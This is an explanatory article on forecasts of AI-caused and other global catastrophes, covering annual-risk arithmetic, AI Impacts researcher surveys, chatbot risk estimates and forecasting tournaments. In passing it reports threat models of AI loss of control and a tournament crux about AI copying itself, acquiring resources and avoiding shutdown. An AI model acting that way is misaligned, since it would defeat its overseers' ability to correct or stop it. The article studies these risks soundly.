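# Forecasts of when AI and other global catastrophes might occur, and how reliable personal predictions of imminent disaster are

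## What is being forecast, and how to read a probability with a date

A forecast of global catastrophe gives the probability of a disaster, usually by a certain date. AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in nuclear war, pandemics and natural hazards have published such forecasts. Individuals, some of them prominent in AI, also warn of disaster within a few years, sometimes without giving a probability.

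Suppose one person puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 10% by 2100 and another puts it at 10% within ten years. The second forecast implies a far more dangerous decade, because the first spreads the same 10% over 74 years, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2100. A newspaper could report either forecast as a one in ten chance, which would hide the difference. The comparison also assumes that both people have the same event in mind, and people who publish such numbers often do not.

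### Which disaster

The word "catastrophe" covers events that differ in size by a factor of millions. Under California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, a "catastrophic risk" involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Bettors on the prediction market Manifold have traded on accidents of similar size. The rules of one such market, reproduced in *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, require AI to directly cause $1 billion of damage and count each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a much higher threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

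Forecasting tournaments commonly define a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Today that means over 800 million deaths. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog essay on one of these tournaments, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, since Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over a few decades. Forecasts depend heavily on the threshold. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 5% chance to an AI-related global catastrophe by the same year, even assuming rapid AI progress.

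Extinction is the death of all humans, or of nearly all where a study sets a threshold. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and practiced forecasters, defined it as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organizers asked separately about extinction and about a global catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, each over several time horizons. Any extinction would also count as a global catastrophe, so a forecaster who gives extinction the higher probability, for the same cause and date, has made a mistake.

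Disempowerment, a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, does not fit on this scale of deaths because it need not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats gradual disempowerment as a separate branch with its own probability, and argues that mortality alone cannot measure how severe an existential catastrophe is. Some surveys combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 10% may mean 9% disempowerment and 1% extinction, or the reverse, and readers cannot tell which. The popular word "doom" is ambiguous in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use it for existential catastrophe, for extinction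 and for permanent disempowerment.

A forecast's horizon (the date or number of years within which the event must happen) matters as much as the outcome. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves objects to equating existential catastrophe with extinction, partly because humanity will inevitably die out at some point. So without a horizon, the probability that humanity goes extinct from one cause or another is close to 100% and is uninformative.

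### From a total to a yearly risk

To compare forecasts with different horizons, one can convert each into an annual risk: the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call the annual risk *r* and assume for the moment that it stays the same. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*. If *P* is the probability that the event happens within those *n* years, then (1 − *r*)^*n* = 1 − *P*, and therefore

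*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

A forecast of 10% by the end of 2100 (*P* = 0.10, *n* = 74) implies an annual risk of about 0.14%. A forecast of 10% within ten years implies about 1.05% a year, which is about seven times as high. The formula can also convert an annual risk into the total risk over any other period.

| Forecast | Constant annual risk | Chance within ten years | Chance by the end of 2100 |
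|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by the end of 2100 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% |
| 50% by the end of 2100 | 0.93% | 8.9% | 50% |
| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 10% | 54% |

If the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2100 implies almost the same risk over the coming decade as a 10% chance within ten years, even though the first forecast sounds much gloomier.

Dividing the total probability by the number of years gives roughly the right annual risk when the total is small, but the error grows as the total rises. A "100-year flood", for example, has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The US Geological Survey's explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* calculates that a house on the floodplain has a 26% chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage. Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, which is too high because it counts mortgages with two or more floods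 more than once. Over a full century the chance of at least one flood is 63%, which leaves a 37% chance of none.

A risk stated per month can also sound lower than it is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested limiting each leading AI company to an existential risk of, for example, 1% a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a hazard of 1% a month adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe within a year, and at the same rate the chance would reach about 70% in ten years.

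The probability in a forecast with a fixed date should also change as time passes. If the annual risk is 0.14% and ten years pass without a catastrophe, the chance of one by 2100 should fall from 10% to about 8.7%, since fewer years remain. A person who still says "10% by 2100" at the start of 2091 is claiming a risk of 1.05% a year. A forecast for "within ten years" is different because the ten-year period restarts each time someone makes the forecast. Someone can repeat it every January without contradiction, as long as the annual risk has not changed, and it never reaches a final date when everyone can check it.

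### Why the risk need not be constant

Assuming a constant rate makes forecasts easier to compare, but it probably describes AI risk poorly. Gan, who defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, distinguishes two kinds of hazard, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "State hazard" comes from running a model of a given capability and builds up with every month of use. "Step hazard" comes from moving to a stronger model and depends on how much capability increases, not how long the increase takes. If step hazard makes up most of the danger, the risk is concentrated in the years of fastest progress. A pause in development would remove step hazard for as long as the pause lasted, but the models already in use would still carry state hazard.

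Biological risk can follow a similar path. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) fits a model to forecasts from the 2022 tournament. In the model, genetically engineered pandemics occur at a low rate until some year after 2030, when a "time of perils" begins and the rate rises. The later this period begins, the higher its rate must be for the model to match the same forecasts.

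The annual figure from the formula is therefore an average, and may not match the risk in any actual year. A forecaster who says "10% by 2100" might believe that all the danger falls in the 2040s. The annual risk would then be about 1% during the 2040s and zero in every other year, so the formula's 0.14% would be wrong for every year. Readers cannot tell from the headline number how the risk is spread over time, which is a good reason to prefer forecasters who give probabilities for several dates.

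### A date for advanced AI is not a date for catastrophe

Many published AI forecasts estimate when a capability will arrive, which is only one step toward harm. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when panelists expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each source defines AGI differently, but it roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and a machine that a laboratory could build is still some way from one that runs factories or armies.

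The chance of an AGI catastrophe is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that a catastrophe follows if it does. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and that, if it arrives, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe soon after. The chance of both within about ten years is then 0.40 × 0.10, or 4%. Someone who read the 40% as the chance of catastrophe would overstate the danger tenfold.

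The sum leaves out AI catastrophes that happen without AGI. If these have a 0.5% chance of happening in the 60% of cases where AGI does not arrive, they add 0.3 percentage points. The delay between AGI's arrival and a catastrophe also matters, because catastrophes that typically came fifteen years after arrival would mostly fall outside the ten-year window.

News of faster progress raises the result, but how much depends on both factors. Doubling the chance of arrival to 80% doubles the result to 8% if the conditional risk stays at 10%, but that risk may change too. Forecasting Research Institute panelists, both optimists and pessimists, argued that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. If the conditional risk rose to 15%, the result would be 12%. But a person can also come to expect AGI many years sooner and, without inconsistency, conclude that the harm is less likely than they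 used to think.

### Averages, conditions and checks

Groups of forecasters rarely agree, and the choice of average can triple the reported figure. If nine researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by nine, is 16.2%, because the few high answers pull it up. Grace and colleagues found the same median and mean for one of their questions on extinction and disempowerment. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would drop below 10% and the median would not change. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, but someone who considers each of the nine equally likely to be right should act on the mean.

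A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress to 2030 is rapid and at 2% if it is slow. An overall forecast also requires the chance of each kind of progress. If, for illustration, rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance, the overall figure would be 0.30 × 10% plus 0.70 × 2%, or 4.4%. Quoting the 10% without its condition would then overstate the overall chance by more than a factor of two.

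Forecasters also need resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. The same institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Without such rules, a forecaster can claim almost any news as a success. They are hardest to write for disempowerment, where a judge would have to rule that the loss of control is permanent.

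A base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, gives a starting estimate. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so hydrologists would expect about ten in a thousand years of river records. The US Geological Survey cautions that new buildings, dams and a changing climate can make the old rate out of date. Base rates are harder to estimate for global catastrophes because the record holds few or none. An empty record does not mean the risk is zero. If the risk were 0.5% a year, there would still be a 61% chance of a century without a catastrophe.

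Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred different events, about ten of them should occur. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence against someone who gave it a 10% chance of happening in that time, but strong evidence against someone who called it nearly certain. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which forecasts of human extinction cannot provide. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) identify slow feedback on accuracy and the lack of good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes as obstacles in this field. Readers therefore have to judge the reliability of people who forecast extinction by their record on nearer and smaller events.

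### Small probabilities and large losses

An unlikely catastrophe can still justify large precautions. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a chapter on existential hazards, calculates the risk from a threat as its probability times its expected severity. A 1% chance of losing 800 million lives is an expected loss of 8 million. A measure that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 800,000 lives in expectation, so a government could reasonably spend a great deal on it even if it believed the catastrophe would almost certainly never happen.

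A strong case for precaution is not evidence that disaster is near, since someone who puts the danger at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can support the same safety rules. An expected loss is also only as accurate as the probability used to calculate it, and estimates of small probabilities can be wrong by a large factor. For a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people, the expected loss is 8 million lives if the chance is 1% and 800,000 if it is 0.1%, and few forecasting methods can reliably tell those two chances apart.

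## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers four times since 2016 when they expect machines to outperform human workers and how likely they think AI is to end in disaster. The respondents know the technology well but, as Grace and colleagues concede in their account of the 2023 survey, have no unusual skill at forecasting.

### How the surveys work

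For the 2023 survey, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. It found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, the invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

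Each respondent saw only a random selection of the survey's questions, so only 1,321 people answered the best-known question on extinction. On several topics, random groups of respondents also saw different wordings of the same question. Because the groups were random, a difference between their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

The latest survey ran in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the surveyors wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the surveyors removed people they had invited by mistake. The surveyors think the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less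 at these venues. The answers also predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

### What the researchers answered

The general question in 2023 was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares the researchers' answers with those of chatbots. With answers this far apart, few respondents can be close to the truth.

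Many individual researchers were also unsure about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), with 64% giving some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In a smaller group that answered a question about other people's views, 55% said that other people's worries about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

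In the December 2024 survey, the median answer to the general question about extinction was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. The commentator Richard Hanania reproduces a chart from the same survey in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. When the surveyors pooled answers to all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%, which is consistent with both accounts.

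| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation of labor by | Extinction or disempowerment, median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% | 18.3% |

The evidence points to a modest rise in alarm at most, even though the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The two figures are probably comparable, since Portfolio's Hungarian translation of the question matches the general version from 2023 and AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from one survey to the next. But people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their minds. Slightly fewer than half the respondents could have answered 10% or more in 2023, and slightly more than half in 2024. The mean rose by only about two percentage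 points, and a different mix of respondents could explain part of that rise, since the response rate fell by a third.

Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became widely known, many researchers evidently came to expect powerful AI sooner without concluding that it was more likely to be fatal. The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while answers to the general extinction question hardly changed. On a separate question about the effects of HLMI if it is built, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

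### What the answers say about timing

The general question does not specify a time frame. A researcher who answers 10% may be thinking of 2035 or of 2300, and the survey results do not distinguish between the two. A newspaper that reports the result as a warning of approaching disaster implies a time frame that the respondents did not give.

One version of the question, which 655 people answered in 2023, sets a limit of 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. If the risk were the same every year, 5% over a century would be about 0.05% a year, or 0.5% over the first ten years, so a hundred-year forecast doesn't necessarily imply a high risk in the next decade.

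Answers to other questions suggest that the typical respondent expected a slow build-up. The median respondent in 2023 gave AI a 10% chance of being vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance thirty years after. Respondents' forecasts put HLMI most likely in the 2040s or later, so machines far beyond human ability would be decades away. The survey also allows for earlier trouble, because the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, though this covers only the arrival of the technology and not any catastrophe that might follow.

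### How the wording moves the answers

In 2023 each respondent received one of three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The first named "future AI advances" as the cause, and the second named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeated the first but added the words "within the next 100 years". Nearly everyone also answered the question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by dividing 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

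| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| HLMI, if it exists, has an extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The probabilities given for loss of control are too high to be consistent with those given for advances in AI generally. Any catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also caused by advances in AI, which could cause other catastrophes too, such as a war fought with new weapons. The probability for loss of control should therefore be no higher than the general one. Its mean was higher, and chance would produce a gap that large between groups of this size less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey found the same pattern. Naming a specific cause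 apparently made disaster seem more likely, even though it narrows the set of disasters that count.

Adding a 100-year limit had less effect than one might expect. The median was the same as in the version with no limit, and the mean was 1.8 points lower. Respondents may think that if AI is going to destroy humanity it will do so within a century, or they may pay little attention to dates. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations because no one answered both versions.

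The question about HLMI produced the lowest mean of the four. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist, which should, if anything, raise the probability of disaster. But they also had to divide 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes, which may have restrained the highest answers. The medians were 5% or 10% on all four questions, which suggests that the typical answer is fairly stable, while the mean depends heavily on how surveyors ask the question. Even the typical answer might change with a different answer format, since members of the public have given far lower estimates of existential risk after seeing the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues think the researchers' training may protect them from such a large effect.

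The wording of the question affects the dates even more. Half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10 and 20 years. The first method put the 50% date 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the second. The surveyors give the two methods equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 falls between the two results.

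The gap between HLMI and the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, is larger. The combined forecast in 2023 put full automation in 2116, 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was still 56 years in the December 2024 survey. This is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

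Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the two questions differed. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of practical obstacles. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions were only about when the machines could be built.

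People can quote the same survey to argue that powerful AI is close (2042) or far off (2098). A reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends against quoting either year alone. It combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the respondents' answers better than a single year does.

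### Who chooses to answer

Critics of the surveys have long suspected that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to reply. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, has ties to the AI safety community, and some researchers recognize its name. The views of the 85% who did not reply are unknown, and if most of them think extinction is impossible, the true median estimate of its probability could be close to zero.

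AI Impacts first replies that if questions about extinction put skeptics off, many should have quit on reaching them, but 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. The median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the final extinction question was among the least worried. This is convincing about people who started the survey, but it provides little evidence about those who ignored the invitation.

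The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning they had discussed the matter a few times at most, again gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. They are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on the survey out of concern about AI. Only about 10% of respondents called the topic a particular interest, so committed safety researchers must have been a small part of the sample.

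AI Impacts also compared groups that replied at different rates. Women were about a third less likely to respond than the average researcher and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who responded gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimates.

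These checks make it unlikely that an excess of worried researchers explains the 5% median. They give less assurance about the mean of 16.2%, because people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and even a modest surplus of them would raise the mean. AI Impacts also ran the checks on the 2023 survey, and a smaller share of researchers answered the next one.

Other critics object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the 2023 survey framed its questions. The article also linked the concern with extinction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI. A researcher who has never considered human extinction must still enter a number, and 5% may just mean "unlikely".

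Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey that let researchers describe their worries in their own words. Only 3% said they were most worried about AI threatening human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation. The survey reached more than 4,000 researchers, but its response rate was just 4%, so it is more exposed to self-selection than the survey it appears to contradict.

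The two findings are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys seem to feel this way. In December 2024, 83% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, Portfolio reports, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The open-ended survey records the concerns researchers raise unprompted, and AI Impacts' survey records the probabilities they give when asked, so neither measures the danger itself.

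AI Impacts describes its survey numbers as rough estimates, though many people who quote them claim more for them. It defends collecting them mainly because people used to say that nobody who works on AI takes the risk of extinction seriously. The surveys refute that claim even if every probability in them is wrong.

### Other groups of experts

People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential-risk and AI safety work answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033.

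At a constant rate, a 25% chance by 2100 would mean about a 4% chance within ten years. People who expect AGI in the early 2030s probably place more of the danger in those years, so this group comes closer to predicting imminent catastrophe than the AI researchers do, though the typical member still thinks humanity will probably get through the century. Its members know the arguments about AI risk better than most researchers do, but many of them chose their careers because they already found those arguments persuasive. They also read and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 59 strangers would be.

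A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 on 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks in their own area of expertise. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their estimates.

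The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in that period if governments and companies carried on as before. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The experts still gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

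These estimates seem far more alarming than those from AI Impacts, largely because "catastrophe" here means something much smaller. More than a million deaths would qualify, which is roughly one eight-hundredth of the threshold for a global catastrophe. More than $100 billion in financial losses would also qualify, even without any deaths, as would severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Environmental harm and unemployment are among the five risks that stayed above 10% with precautions, and experts may well have been thinking of economic or social damage when they rated them. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that used the higher threshold produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

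Readers also cannot add the 24 probabilities together, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk, and a reckless race between companies might have caused it. If each risk had exactly a 5% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. The chance might be little higher than the 12% given to the largest single risk with precautions in place if most of the imagined catastrophes were the same few events under different headings. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for the combined probability, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

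Opinions on policy are an even less direct guide to the probability of disaster. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents split almost evenly over whether faster, slower or unchanged progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The difference may reflect growing alarm or just a different sample and question.

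### Asking the chatbots

In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from 33 developers. He asked each model for a probability and a short explanation, and repeated every query five times.

The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Letting the models reason more before answering barely changed the estimates. In 88% of cases, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

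Kauk concludes that the 241 answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Language models learn from human writing, including news reports and papers about surveys of AI risk, and developers then train them further on how to respond. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and other answers may draw on the same material without mentioning it. The typical answer of 10% also lies between the widely reported median and mean of the 2023 survey. The models' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts, whose average would have a margin of error well under one percentage point.

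The higher estimates from more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, are harder to explain as simple repetition. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk considers whether better models might have some understanding of what AI systems can do, but his data cannot show this, since price is only a rough guide to capability. Newer models' estimates were also closer together than those of older models, as one would expect if the newer ones had learned from more of the same texts. A better test would be to train a model without any published risk estimates and see whether it still answered 10%. For now, a person who reads about the surveys and then asks a chatbot is probably getting much of the same information twice.

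## Forecasting panels and tournaments

AI Impacts' surveys collect quick answers from people who have no unusual skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, uses a slower method. It brings specialists together with people who have predicted other events accurately, and asks them to explain their forecasts. It ran a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller debate about AI in 2023, and has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts since 2025.

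### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate on short-run questions in earlier tournaments. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary of the event, reverses these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so there must have been more than 80.

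Participants went through four stages. They first made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then compared arguments in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organizers mixed the two groups, so people who thought AI fairly harmless had to discuss it with people who studied its dangers. Finally, each team read another team's written case, and its members could revise their forecasts again. Participants could update their forecasts until October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

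The organizers wanted to reward accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped other people forecast better. They could judge accuracy on short-term questions once the answers were known, but questions about 2100 would take too long to resolve, and they could not pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. Shortly before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had proposed instead testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. On the long-run questions, participants therefore also forecast what others would say and could earn bonuses for coming close.

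This method, called reciprocal scoring, rewards a forecaster for guessing the median answer of a group of careful strangers. She expects them to be looking for the truth, so her own best estimate of the truth is also a good guess at their answer. This gives her a reason to think harder about the question, even if nobody ever learns the outcome.

The incentive weakens once a forecaster knows that the others disagree with her. If she puts the risk at 8% but expects a group median of 1%, she should predict 1% for the group. She can still report 8% as her own view, but she earns nothing extra if that view is right. Reciprocal scoring can encourage people to understand the group's views without giving them a reason to adopt them, and members of a group can score well even if they all make the same mistake.

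### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts at the end of the tournament.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

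Both groups thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 was very unlikely. The experts' median was about 1 in 290, and the superforecasters' was 1 in 10,000. The experts placed most of the risk after 2030. If the annual risk is constant within each period, their medians imply about 0.04% a year up to 2030, 0.24% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.15% a year for the rest of the century.

The experts' forecast was furthest from the superforecasters' as a ratio for 2030, when it was 35 times as high, and less than six times as high for 2100, although the gap in percentage points was largest for 2100. Ratios between very small numbers are not very reliable, however. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, and few people could have a reason to choose that over one in 100,000.

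According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert across all fields gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave about 9% and 1%. AI accounted for about a quarter of the superforecasters' catastrophe estimate, and nuclear war and pandemics for most of the rest.

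People who cite the tournament often report only one of the two groups' forecasts. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI this century as about 3%, which was the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was one-eighth of that. The experts' figure also comes from only 29 people, who had agreed to spend months on a tournament about existential risk. AI specialists with no interest in the subject would probably have declined.

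### Why debate barely moved either side

The participants exchanged millions of words, but the two groups finished almost as far apart on AI as they had started. This puzzled the organizers, since both sides had reasons to persuade and to listen.

Each side also had a plausible reason to discount the other. A superforecaster could suspect that people who study AI risk chose the field because they were already worried. An expert could reply that skill at predicting elections and wars over a year or two may not carry over to a technology with no precedent. Nothing that happened between June and October 2022 could show which side was right. The participants also had many other questions to answer, so they may not have examined the arguments about AI closely enough.

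In 2023 the institute tested that last explanation by giving a smaller group a single subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the "concerned" participants, who were all domain experts, and 0.12% among the "skeptical" participants, who were mostly superforecasters.

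The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's population stays below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The organizers had wanted a broader definition that included a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but could not write satisfactory resolution criteria for it. A large and prosperous population living permanently under the control of machines would therefore not count, so disempowerment of that kind cannot explain the concerned group's 20%.

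Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the leading candidates was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Their answers implied that learning the outcome of one of the best cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

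One piece of evidence may do little to bring the two sides together, even when both respond to it correctly. Suppose both learn something that is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of odds by five, so the concerned person goes from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 56%, and the skeptic from 0.12% (about 1 to 832) to 0.6%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 55. To reach 20%, the skeptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe.

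The two groups' forecasts for this century differed by a factor of more than a hundred, but their forecasts for the distant future were much closer. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that people respond to dangers as they appear. The concerned group tended to think that building machines more capable than humans is dangerous by default and could happen within decades.

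The project's participants studied one another's arguments at length and still did not converge, which makes inattention a less likely explanation for the original stalemate. But the sample was only 22 people, and the institute picked them because they disagreed, so their medians do not represent experts or superforecasters in general.

Some critics see a gap this wide as a reason to ignore the numbers. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a government should ask for the evidence behind a forecast of extinction, just as it would if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. According to the essay, no validated model or method supports such forecasts, so precise figures can make a vague intuition look like a measurement.

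The objection is strong against treating 12% or 2.13% as a measured risk, but weaker against using the forecasts to find out what informed people believe and where they disagree, which is how the organizers defend them. A government cannot avoid the problem by refusing to use numbers, because any decision about how much to spend on precautions assumes some rough level of risk.

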